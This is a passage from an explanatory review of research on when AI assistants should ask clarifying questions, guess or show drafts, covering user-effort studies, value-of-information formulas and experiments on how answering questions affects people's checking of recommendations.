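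The citations supported the reports about as well for vague questions as for clear ones. This makes the problem easy to miss, since someone who checks the sources will find them sound even if the report answers a different question from the one they had in mind.

In three of the four kinds of omission, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice that anything was missing. The comparison leaves out runs in which the agent asked a question, because it held off answering. Agents probably noticed the larger gaps and missed the smaller ones, which were also easier to fill by guessing, so the result doesn't show that stating assumptions makes answers worse. Stating an assumption also helps the user correct it, since a user who meant something else and reads "I have assumed you mean bleeding in the lungs" knows at once what went wrong.

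The open models tested in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) never asked clarifying questions. The paper gives the example of a bank customer who tells a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account, triggering overdraft fees. In the experiments, models saw the plan that a person expected in a planning puzzle and had to work out the person's hidden goals. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 44% and 75% of these goals, depending on the type of puzzle. However, the prompts told the models to name the goals straight away, which did little to encourage questions.

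### Would a person do better?

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people directly. It treats the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see everything that matters. The assistant sees only the conversation, not the task the user has in mind or how much of it they have worked out so far. After each message, it has to decide whether to keep talking or start work.

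A simulated user might open with "I need something to keep him busy" when the goal is to buy a toy excavator for a child aged three or over. The assistant had up to 15 turns to find out more. After each turn, the researchers separately asked it to rank 15 similar options, one of which was the intended task. They counted a success if the assistant ranked that task first when it committed to an answer. Random guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time.

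| Model | Shopping | Professional work | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 models | 22.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9% | 40.0% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.6% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 53.9% | 27.4% | 29.3% |

All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the shopping task when the researchers told them exactly what to buy, so most of their trouble was in finding out what the user wanted. GPT-5.4 typically chose a product within about two turns. Longer conversations didn't guarantee success either, since Qwen3.5-9B took more than six turns on average and found the right product only 15.8% of the time.

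These rates may understate how well the models would do in practice. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning or set it as low as possible. Success also required finding one exact product among very similar ones, even though a child who would love the intended excavator might be just as happy with one of the others.

Fifty people then took the assistant's place in an easier version of the shopping task, with five products and a user who began with a more specific request. They succeeded 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model (GLM-5.1) and about 25% for the median model. With so few products and people, their lead over GLM-5.1 could easily be due to chance, but their lead over the median model is less likely to be.

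Dai and colleagues also had the models guess the product after reading the people's conversations. The models' median success rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as the people's. The models could work out what the user wanted once somebody had asked the right questions, but they were weak at getting that information themselves.

This suggests that people learned more from the conversation than assistants did before they had to guess. They didn't seem to be better at guessing, and they still got it wrong about half the time.

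### Why do models presume common ground?

Common ground is what both partners in a conversation know and know that they share. For the traveller and last year's travel agent, that includes the toddler. A new assistant doesn't know about the toddler, but it tends to answer as if the request contained everything it needed.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took real conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another. For each message that person sent, they had GPT-3.5 write a replacement based on the conversation up to that point. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to include a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a simple acknowledgement. In the emotional support and persuasion conversations, it never asked a clarifying question.

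GPT-3.5 is an old model, but *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) later found similar behaviour in records of real use. Users clarified things in 6% of their messages and AI assistants in 2% of theirs. The paper concludes that models clarify a third as often as humans, but this compares users with assistants. When people played the assistant in another set of conversations, they also clarified only 2% of the time.

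A clearer difference was that AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. They also asked few follow-up questions. Their users asked about 16 times as many, whereas users talking to a person playing the assistant asked only 1.7 times as many as that person did. An assistant can deal with an unclear request by giving a long answer that covers several possibilities, like the barman who lists every drink. This works less well when someone looking for a hotel hasn't mentioned their toddler, because the assistant can't list hotels for every kind of guest.

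Shaikh and colleagues also gave several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, opening messages from real chats. The models answered directly in 96% of the cases where no question was needed, but asked the right kind of question in only 2% of the cases where the researchers thought one was needed. Some of those cases are debatable, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", because many people who ask that would rather have a list of causes than a question in return.

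Training is one likely reason AI assistants tend to answer incomplete requests without asking questions first. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of replies in which a person or another AI has marked one as better. A direct answer looks useful immediately, while a question only helps once the user replies, which the judge doesn't see. In one widely used collection of such pairs, the 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. As the researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on this data, its choices of when to ask or acknowledge matched those of human supporters less and less.

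Preference training can't be the whole explanation. Before that training, the Mistral model asked clarifying questions in only 0.5% of its messages, compared with 3.1% for human supporters. It had already learned to chat from example conversations, only 12% of which contained any question from the assistant.

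## Is answering an assistant's questions easier than writing a full request?

If an assistant asked "Is anyone travelling with you?", the traveller could type "a two-year-old" without working out that the child was worth mentioning. Experiments suggest that answering simple questions like this feels easier than writing a full request, and that the assistant learns at least as much from the answers. But answering isn't clearly quicker, and the advantage shrinks when there are many questions or each one needs a long answer.

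A fair comparison has to take account of how much the assistant learns. Someone who answers one question has done less work than someone who writes a page, but the assistant also knows less about them. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, combine the two in a total that a good method should keep low:

α × C + β × A

Here C is the work the person does, such as the number of words they type, and A is how far the assistant's choices differ from the ones the person would have made. α and β set how much each matters. Li and colleagues gave everyone in their experiment about the same amount of time and compared how much the assistant learned.

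### Five minutes of writing or five minutes of answers

The experiment had 388 participants, most of them recruited online. Each person conveyed their views on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of characters look like an email address. They did this in one of several ways:

| Method | What participants did | People (articles, bread, email) |
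|---|---|---|
| Written paragraph | Described their views in as much detail as they could, in up to five minutes | 30, 30, 26 |
| Yes-or-no questions | Answered questions such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" | 31, 30, 19 |
| Open questions | Answered questions such as what they do in their free time, and why | 31, 31, 19 |
| Invented examples | Judged cases that GPT-4 made up, such as an article on fusion cuisine | 30, 30, 20 |
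| Real examples | Judged existing news articles, picked at random or for variety | 61, 0, 0 |

Everyone with the same subject then judged the same test cases (16 articles, 28 bread thefts or 54 email addresses), and GPT-4 predicted each person's judgements from what they had written or answered. The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual judgement. For example, if GPT-4 gave an 80% chance that someone would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 if they said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

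Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs on all three subjects, although the study was too small to be sure of the difference on bread. Open questions did better than paragraphs on articles and email addresses, and about as well on bread.

These comparisons use a measure that rewards methods for learning quickly. In a later version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) also compare the predictions at the end of the five minutes. Asking questions still generally led to better predictions, but often not by a statistically significant margin, because GPT-4 did most of its learning early on. A traveller may therefore get most of the benefit from the first few questions.

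Written paragraphs also did poorly on email addresses, where they made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". They had presumably seen many .edu addresses but didn't think of them while writing. Showing participants invented examples was the only method that reliably improved these predictions, perhaps because participants could react to an unusual address without having to think of it themselves.

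### Did the questions take less effort?

Participants rated how mentally demanding their task was from 1 to 7. According to the paper's abstract, answering questions took less effort than writing a request or judging examples, but the introduction describes the effort as "comparable (or less)". The ratings support the introduction. Participants found answering yes-or-no questions and judging examples easier than writing, but not every kind of question was easier than writing on every subject. Judging examples was one of the easier methods, so the abstract overstates the result when it claims that questions took less effort than judging examples.

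Even the cautious version favours answering questions. People who answered questions continued for about five minutes, while those who wrote a full request could stop early. If answering felt no harder and gave GPT-4 at least as much information, then it took less perceived effort to convey the same information.

However, each participant tried only one method, so nobody could say which of two was easier. The groups also rated different things, "writing your answer" for the writers and "interacting with the chatbot" for the others. A tedious but undemanding chat might get a low rating on this scale even if people would rather not repeat it.

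The researchers also asked for an unusually thorough paragraph. They told writers to explain every detail, and suggested that those working on email addresses imagine a regex, a pattern programmers use to check text. Few people would put that much work into a hotel request. Instead of answering five questions, they would often write a single sentence that doesn't mention the toddler.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on the ratings themselves. The researchers recruited about 40 people for each of several versions of a news-recommendation task. Some people answered open questions. Others chose between two kinds of article, and some of those had to decode the choices from a list of ones and zeros. One person in this last group wrote, "I was thoroughly confused". Yet people rated all the versions about equally demanding. If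 ratings don't differ between plain and coded questions, they could easily miss a real difference between answering questions and writing a request. The study doesn't test that difference directly, because no group wrote a request.

### Newer tests of whole tasks

In *Asking Questions the Right Way*, Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) had the same people work on complex tasks with both an ordinary chatbot and a system that questioned them and then wrote a detailed prompt for them. Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that Li and colleagues had also used to word their question. The average rating fell from 39.6 with the ordinary chatbot to 21.7 with the questioning system. Everyone got a satisfactory result from the first prompt the system wrote, but needed between one and twelve attempts when writing their own prompts.

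This is a large improvement, but only four people took part. Besides asking questions, the system looked up good practice for the task, wrote the prompt, had other models judge the draft and revised it. Participants may have found the work easier because they didn't have to write the prompt, whether or not the questions were easy to answer. A better test would give another group the same help with writing but no questions.

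Ghosh (2026) found in *Less Back-and-Forth* that a fuller written request can work better than answering a chatbot's questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each worked on four tasks, starting from short requests such as "Plan a vacation in Europe". In one version, the chatbot asked up to three questions before answering. In another, the researchers rewrote the request using a checklist that covered the chatbot's role or rules, the context and the format of the answer.

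| Request | Average quality (out of 8) | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5.67 | 1.00 |
| Short, followed by the chatbot's questions | 6.67 | 1.96 |
| Rewritten with the checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 |

The people who ran the tests also judged the results, and they already knew what a good request should contain. The study measured the number of exchanges and the length of the text, but not the effort of filling in the checklist. A traveller who already knows everything they want may well be better off writing it all at once. But a traveller who doesn't mention their toddler usually hasn't thought about that detail yet, and a heading as general as "context" may not remind them to include it.

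### Seven seconds per question

If answering questions saves effort, it might also save time. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) measured how long people take to answer and when they want to stop.

Participants chose a category of Amazon products and read about one product in it. The description then disappeared, and they had to find the product by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions about whether some feature was relevant to it. After each answer they saw pictures of the 16 most likely products, and they could stop whenever they liked. The system corrected any wrong answers for one group and used the other group's answers as given.

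| | System used the correct answers | System used people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Median questions answered per product | 7 | 14 |
| Average time per question | 7.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
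| Stopped because they got tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |

Almost everyone in the first group (98%) said the questions were easy to answer. But answering 11.4 questions at 7.1 seconds each takes about 81 seconds. In that time, the average typist in the search study by Ong and colleagues, at 46 words a minute, could write about 62 words.

The full Lisbon request ("Find me a hotel in Lisbon for the weekend of the 12th for me and a two-year-old, on a quiet street, under 150 euros a night") has 26 words. The 14 words about the toddler, the quiet street and the budget would take about 18 seconds to type. Three questions at seven seconds each would take 21 seconds, so they wouldn't save the traveller time. If answering is easier, it must be mainly because the traveller doesn't have to think of the three details unprompted.

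This comparison is rough. The traveller has to enter a number instead of clicking when asked about the budget, and has to wait for each new question. On the other hand, the 18 seconds don't include any time spent deciding what to write.

### What wrong answers do to a series of questions

The second group answered almost twice as many questions as the first, although they made fewer mistakes, because their mistakes sent the system in the wrong direction. A little information theory shows how much harm this can do. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely and each answer has a probability ε of being wrong, the average information gained from a question is

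1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

A perfectly reliable answer gives 1 bit. Excluding "not sure" answers, 13.5% of the second group's answers were wrong, which reduces the gain to 0.43 bits per answer. The system would therefore need more than twice as many questions to learn the same amount.

The formula assumes that mistakes are random, but in this study people answered a few questions wrong almost every time. Clearer wording might have fixed those questions. The system's standard wording ("Is [entity] relevant to the product you are looking for?") was awkward, and a shopper might reasonably disagree with the product description about what is relevant.

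The participants were also remembering a product the researchers had given them, and may have missed or forgotten some of its features. Travellers are unlikely to forget whether they have a toddler, so they would probably make fewer mistakes on questions like that. Answers about taste are harder to assess because there is no product description to check them against.

### When answering is no longer easier

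A question helps only if the person can answer it. In the product study, "not sure" answers took 10.8 seconds on average and correct ones took 6.6, so people took longest over the answers that provided the system with the least information. Someone who has never thought about street noise might also hesitate over "How many decibels can you sleep through?"

Irrelevant questions also waste effort. In one conversation from the 2025 version of Li and colleagues' paper, a participant told the model Mixtral that they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral then asked about little else. More than ten questions later, the participant asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral asked whether they had read about how running could help in post-apocalyptic emergencies. Some participants in the study by Handa and colleagues made similar complaints about GPT-4's open questions, which were sometimes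 repetitive.

Open questions can also leave the user with most of the writing. One question from GPT-4 asked people to name their hobbies and explain why these captivated them. Another asked which parts of Reddit someone visited, and the participant offered "the first five that come to mind". Participants had a topic to start from, unlike someone writing a request from scratch, but they still had to search their memory and put the answer into words. Answering "Tell me about your ideal hotel" would take the traveller much the same work as writing the original request.

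But an open question can be worth the extra work, because one answer can tell the assistant several things. When GPT-4 made the predictions in Handa and colleagues' study, open questions were far more useful than questions that offered a choice between two kinds of article. "Who is travelling, and what do you need to sleep well?" could reveal that the user is bringing a toddler, needs a cot and wants a quiet street. Learning all this through yes-or-no questions would take at least three turns.

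Short answers can be easy to misread, too. One participant said "no" when asked whether an email address should contain at least one period after the @ symbol. GPT-4o concluded that the participant would reject "user@domain.edu", but they accepted it. Li and colleagues treat the "no" as a mistaken answer. But the participant may have meant that a period wasn't required, in which case the answer was consistent and GPT-4o misinterpreted it. Someone writing a sentence would have been more likely to make this clear.

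None of these studies asked the same people to compare yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions on the same task. A study that did so should also record how much the assistant learns from each answer, because the easiest question to answer may be one whose answer the assistant could have guessed. Multiple choice looks promising for asking about a budget, since ticking "100 to 150 euros" takes little thought, but the options have to include what the person wants.

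### Feeling that nothing is missing

People who find a method easy may also overestimate how much it has covered. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants wrote paragraphs about articles, then rated how well they had covered their own preferences. The average was 5.3 out of 7. After they judged the test articles, the average was 3.9. In the bread task, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Part of the fall may reflect a change in the question, because the later one asked specifically about issues raised by the test cases. Still, the fall fits the earlier evidence that people overestimate how much they have conveyed.

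Answering questions doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the study by Handa and colleagues, some people chose between pairs that GPT-4 had written without help from a mathematical model. They thought these questions had covered their preferences well, but changed their minds after seeing the test articles. GPT-4's questions hadn't led to more accurate predictions either. A traveller who has answered ten questions about pools, breakfast and parking might likewise feel that they have told the assistant enough.

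Handa and colleagues got better results by having a program choose what to compare. GPT-4 first listed ten features of news articles, such as whether they discussed science. The program then estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and looked for the pair of options that would reduce its uncertainty the most. GPT-4 turned this pair into a plain question, with sample articles. The program assumed that a person chooses option A over option B with probability

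P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

where each option's score is the sum of the weights of its features. If a traveller gives a quiet street a weight of 2 and a central location a weight of 1, they should choose the quiet hotel over the central one 73% of the time. If they keep choosing the central one, the program lowers its estimate of how much quiet matters to them.

The researchers also asked people to rank the ten features, but these rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights the program had learned. That isn't surprising, because a ranking doesn't show how much more one thing matters than another, and neither do most written requests. If a traveller asks for a "quiet and central" hotel, the assistant has to guess what they would give up, and one choice between two hotels could reveal more about that than another sentence of description.

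### Do models ask better questions than people?

All of this depends on someone thinking of good questions. Rothe and colleagues' one-player Battleship experiment showed that people aren't especially good at this. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) used a two-player version of the game to compare people with language models.

One player, the captain, tries to sink ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares. The captain can take up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who can see the whole board. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. The researchers then had three models play as captain on the same boards, with GPT-5 answering their questions. To score the questions, they assumed that 10% of answers would be wrong, so a question could gain at most 0.531 bits of information.

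People's questions gained 0.351 bits of information on average. Weaker models often asked questions that couldn't give the captain any new information (18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's), while people and GPT-5 rarely did. People and GPT-5 also asked only about eight questions per game, whereas the weaker models asked nearly all 15 allowed, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them all at the start.

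When the models wrote up to ten possible questions and a program picked the most informative one, the average gain rose to as much as 0.50 bits, well above the human average, and the pointless questions almost disappeared. Stronger models may need less help from such a program, and those released since GPT-5 may need less still.

However, better questions alone raised the weaker models' scores by less than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how accurately the captain hits the ships. The scores rose far more when the program also used the answers to decide where to shoot and when to ask. With all of this help, Llama-4-Scout's score went from 0.367 to 0.764, and it beat human players in 82% of comparisons. Like the unaided models, an assistant that asks about children and then recommends a room above a bar makes poor use of the answer.

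Choosing good questions is also easier in Battleship than in hotel booking. The program can generate a large sample of boards that fit what the captain knows, and use it to estimate how useful each question would be. Generating a realistic sample of travellers is much harder. This may be why Grand and colleagues found GPT-5 at least as good as the average person at Battleship, while in the study by Dai and colleagues, people did better than most models at finding out what a simulated shopper wanted.

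The score also doesn't measure how hard a question is to answer. A question that divides the possible boards exactly in half gets the top score even if the partner has to count squares to answer it. Handa and colleagues limited each option to two features partly to spare people that sort of effort. Their program could ask only about the ten features GPT-4 had listed, so a version for hotels would never ask about a toddler if "suitable for small children" wasn't on the list.

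## When should an assistant ask, guess or show a draft?

An assistant should ask a question when the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the user's effort in answering. If it is fairly sure what the user wants, or if a mistake would be easy to fix, it should guess or show a draft. However, the assistant has to estimate each of these factors, and people check the result less carefully once they have answered a question.

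### What is a question worth?

The *value of information* is the expected gain in the result from learning something before acting. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. For a clarifying question, it is

V = Σ P(answer) × (best expected result after that answer) − (best expected result now)

where P(answer) is the probability of each possible answer. The question is worth asking if V is greater than its cost to the user in time, effort and annoyance.

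Suppose an assistant receives the request "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for the weekend of the 12th" and estimates a 70% chance of a business trip and a 30% chance of a family trip. A hotel that fits the trip is worth 10 points to the traveller, and one that doesn't is worth 2. If the assistant guesses "business", the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points. If the traveller said which trip it was, the value would be 10. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it inconveniences the traveller by less than 2.4 points. If the assistant is 95% sure, guessing yields 9.6 points and the limit falls to 0.4.

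Multiplying the chance of a wrong guess by the loss from it gives the same figures (0.3 × 8 = 2.4). So a question can be worth asking even when the assistant is nearly certain, if a mistake would be bad enough. If the booking is non-refundable and the wrong hotel is worth −40, the limit at 95% certainty is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5.

A question is less valuable when its answers are unreliable. If 10% of answers are wrong, the question's value at 70% certainty falls from 2.4 to 1.6. At 95% certainty it falls to zero, because even after hearing "family" the assistant should still think a business trip is more likely. Few people would answer this question wrongly, but in the product search experiment by Zou and colleagues, 12 to 17% of answers were wrong.

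A bigger problem is that the assistant can only weigh possibilities it has thought of. If it never considers a family trip, it will be certain of its guess and see no value in asking. The calculation also assumes that the traveller has a goal to report, an assumption Jo and colleagues object to.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this kind of reasoning to office software. LookOut, a program built at Microsoft, read the email the user had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked whether to open it, or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value.

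Horvitz gives the method without example values, so these are invented:

| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing if the probability is below 40%, ask if it is between 40% and 75%, and open the calendar if it is above 75%. An unwanted calendar is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for opening it should then be higher. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves. A hotel assistant could similarly offer a setting to always ask before paying.

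Another of Horvitz's principles is to do less when uncertain, but to do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user pick. Similarly, a hotel assistant could offer a shortlist without booking anything. Horvitz explains how LookOut worked but doesn't report whether people got more done with it.

### When does a draft beat a question?

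A draft contains a guess that the user can correct before it does any harm. The traveller has to read it every time, but has to correct it only when the guess is wrong. With a 30% chance of a wrong guess, a draft beats a question when

extra reading + 0.3 × correction < answering

where each term is a cost to the traveller. If the extra reading costs 0.2, a correction costs 1 and answering costs 1, the draft costs 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If a correction costs 3, because the traveller has to explain what is wrong and wait for another search, the draft costs 1.1 and the question is slightly better.

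A draft can also prompt the traveller to mention something the assistant would never have asked about, such as a fear of lifts. For someone who hasn't formed a preference yet, comparing real hotels may be more useful than any question. But if a draft would take an hour to produce, asking is a faster way to find out that a toddler is coming, and a booking the traveller has already paid for doesn't count as a draft.

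The formula assumes that the traveller notices the wrong guess, which people often fail to do.

### Learning which questions are worth asking

An assistant usually can't calculate the value of every possible question. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used trial and error to train an assistant to choose valuable questions. They used image generation because a picture contains far more details than anyone would list.

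They started with long descriptions of photographs and used a language model to split each one into separate details. They hid between 1 and 15 details, picking important ones more often, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the whole description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The assistant (the small model Qwen3-8B) then wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was

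R = hidden details recovered / all hidden details

so recovering six details out of eight earned 0.75. The assistant tried each request 32 times, and the training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that request. A detail that was easy to guess raised the score of nearly every attempt, so the assistant gained little from guessing it and more from asking good questions.

When the assistant could ask a patient simulated user one question per hidden detail, training raised its recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so it had learned to ask better questions without getting better at guessing. If it chose for itself when to stop, it tended to ask too few questions and recovered less. This isn't surprising, because it had a fixed number of questions during training and never practised making that choice.

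The researchers then had 76 people complete 456 rounds, half with the original assistant and half with the trained one. In each round, participants looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions for as long as they liked. A separate model scored how similar the results were to the original, and the table gives the improvement over the participant's first prompt:

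| Average per round | Original assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Length of the round | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The trained assistant's gains were about twice as large, although both were small on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. Participants didn't rate the images, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the difference.

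Both assistants kept asking questions until the participant stopped them, so the trained assistant asked fewer because people stopped it sooner. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they felt they had said enough. But the trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer and less often had a yes-or-no answer, so people may have tired of them sooner. The time saving is also hard to interpret, because the trained assistant generated only about half as much text, including its hidden reasoning, and participants may have spent less time waiting.

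Participants' first prompts were fairly long (a median of 74 words) but still left out details they could give when asked. They could look at the photograph throughout, so they hadn't forgotten these details, and their goal was fully formed. They must have either found the details too much work to include or not realised that they mattered.

### Should questions come before or after the results?

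An assistant helping someone book a hotel can ask about the trip before it searches, or show some hotels first and then ask what to change. *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search* (Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas, 2022) works out how many questions would be best in each case. It extends the economic model of search, which predicts that people will write fewer queries when each one takes more work.

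If the questions come after the results, the amount of useful material found is

g = Q^α (1 + F)^γ A^β

Here Q is the number of requests the user writes, F is the number of rounds of questions for each request, and A is the number of results they examine each time. The exponents set how much each of these contributes. The user's total effort is

Q × (C_q + F × C_f + (1 + F) × A × C_a)

where C_q is the cost of writing a request, C_f the cost of answering a round of questions and C_a the cost of examining one result. The least effort for a given amount of useful material comes from

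F = (γ − β)(C_q − C_f) / ((α − γ)C_f) − 1

provided that α is greater than γ, γ is greater than β, and a request costs more than an answer. Suppose α is 0.8, γ is 0.6, β is 0.3, and answering takes 7 seconds. If writing a new request takes 30 seconds, the best number of rounds is about four. If it takes only 15 seconds, the best number is less than one. The model therefore predicts that questions are most useful to people who find requests hard to write.

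When an assistant asks its questions first, each round makes the original request more effective. Azzopardi and colleagues predict that an assistant with better questions will then need fewer of them, because another question adds little to a request that is already clear. The shorter conversations with the trained image assistant fit this, if people stopped because they had said enough. However, the formula behind the prediction doesn't follow from the paper's previous equation, apparently because some of its signs are wrong. The prediction is still plausible when questions are already good, but very poor questions should also lead to fewer rounds, because they aren't worth answering.

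The model is entirely theoretical, and Azzopardi and colleagues didn't estimate its numbers from real searches. It also assumes the same average costs and benefits for every user and question. It is therefore better for predicting what happens when one cost changes than for deciding whether to ask a particular traveller about a particular hotel.

### How quickly does a late answer lose its value?

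An agent can also ask in the middle of a job, but by then it may have done a lot of work on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

where C is the share of the work so far that depended on the missing information and can't be undone. If half of the hotel assistant's work depended on assuming a business trip, the answer is worth at most 1.2 instead of 2.4. Once the assistant has paid for a non-refundable room, it may be worth nothing.

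To measure the decline, the researchers ran agents more than 6,000 times on 84 versions of tasks with something missing. At a chosen point in each run, they inserted a message from the user supplying the missing information, such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The agents couldn't ask for it themselves. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information was the goal:

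| When the agent learned the goal | Using online tools | Office work | Repairing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 20% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 11% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 8% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 10% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 8% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 12% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 12% | 46% |

Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the work. This is roughly true of the tasks with online tools, but not of code repair, where learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. Perhaps an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can recover from choosing the wrong tools. Agents usually failed the office tasks even with the full request, so those results don't show much.

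The steep fall is also based on only 18 combinations of task and model in the first column, of which 14 succeeded at the 10% point and 9 at the 30% point. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" usually meant the first action. The result is good evidence for settling the goal before starting a short job, but it doesn't show that an agent has to ask within the first six minutes of an hour-long one.

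Agents could do without other information for longer. When the online-tool tasks left out an input, such as which data source to use, the success rate was 46% if a message supplied it 10% of the way through, 36% if the message came halfway through, and 33% if it never came. When the message came 90% of the way through, the rate was only 25%, so the late message may have disrupted the work. But late messages about all the main kinds of missing information still helped with code repair, so the abstract's claim that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none is wrong.

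### Do people check less after answering questions?

So far, the rule counts the effort of answering as the only drawback of a question. But answering may also change how carefully people read the result. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation immediately.

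Each decision had three parts, and each part had a firm requirement and an open preference. Someone choosing a smart lock, for example, needed it installed within a week but could install it themselves or have someone else do it. The questions covered the preferences for two of the three parts. The assistant always followed the answers, but two of its three recommendations broke a firm requirement. It might suggest a lock that the user could install themselves, as they wanted, but that took two weeks to arrive.

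| | No questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations where the user named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
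| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent about a third less time reviewing recommendations and accepted more faulty ones. They didn't report significantly more trust in the assistant, so they seem to have thought the particular recommendation needed less checking.

After being asked questions, people accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was in the other part. They also named the fault less often when it was in a part they had been asked about (23%, compared with 37%). A traveller who has just answered "quiet or central?" may see that the hotel is quiet, feel that the choice of hotel is settled, and miss that it costs 180 euros a night.

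The increase from 39% to 52% probably overstates how much less careful people became. The assistant used the preferences of people who had answered questions but picked options at random for the others, who therefore had more reasons to ask for changes. Someone who rejected the smart lock because they didn't want to install it themselves may not have noticed the delivery date. How often people named the fault is a better test of attention, and that difference (30% and 38%) wasn't statistically significant. Acceptance of correct recommendations rose about as much as acceptance of faulty ones, so people became more accepting in general but not clearly worse at telling the two apart.

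People named fewer of the faults near a question, which is better evidence that they were paying less attention. But they may have read those parts less closely because the assistant had asked about them, or because the text matched the preference they had just given. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. The decisions were also imaginary, and people might check more carefully if they were about to pay.

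The effect is a better reason to avoid trivial questions than to avoid asking altogether. Suppose the hotel assistant breaks one of the traveller's limits in 10% of its recommendations, and each mistake that gets through causes a loss of 8. Even if the whole 13-point rise really comes from reduced attention, the added loss is 0.1 × 0.13 × 8, or about 0.1. That is small compared with the 2.4 the question is worth when the assistant is 70% sure, but about a quarter of the 0.4 it is worth at 95%.

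Inattention is a bigger problem for drafts, because they depend on the user noticing a wrong guess. People who hadn't answered any questions still left the faulty paragraph unchanged 57% of the time. If the traveller misses a wrong guess that often, the expected loss from showing a draft rises from 0.5 to about 1.7, which is more than the loss from asking the question. A family might spot a business hotel more easily than a late delivery, but the assistant shouldn't rely on that.

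### How could an assistant keep people checking?

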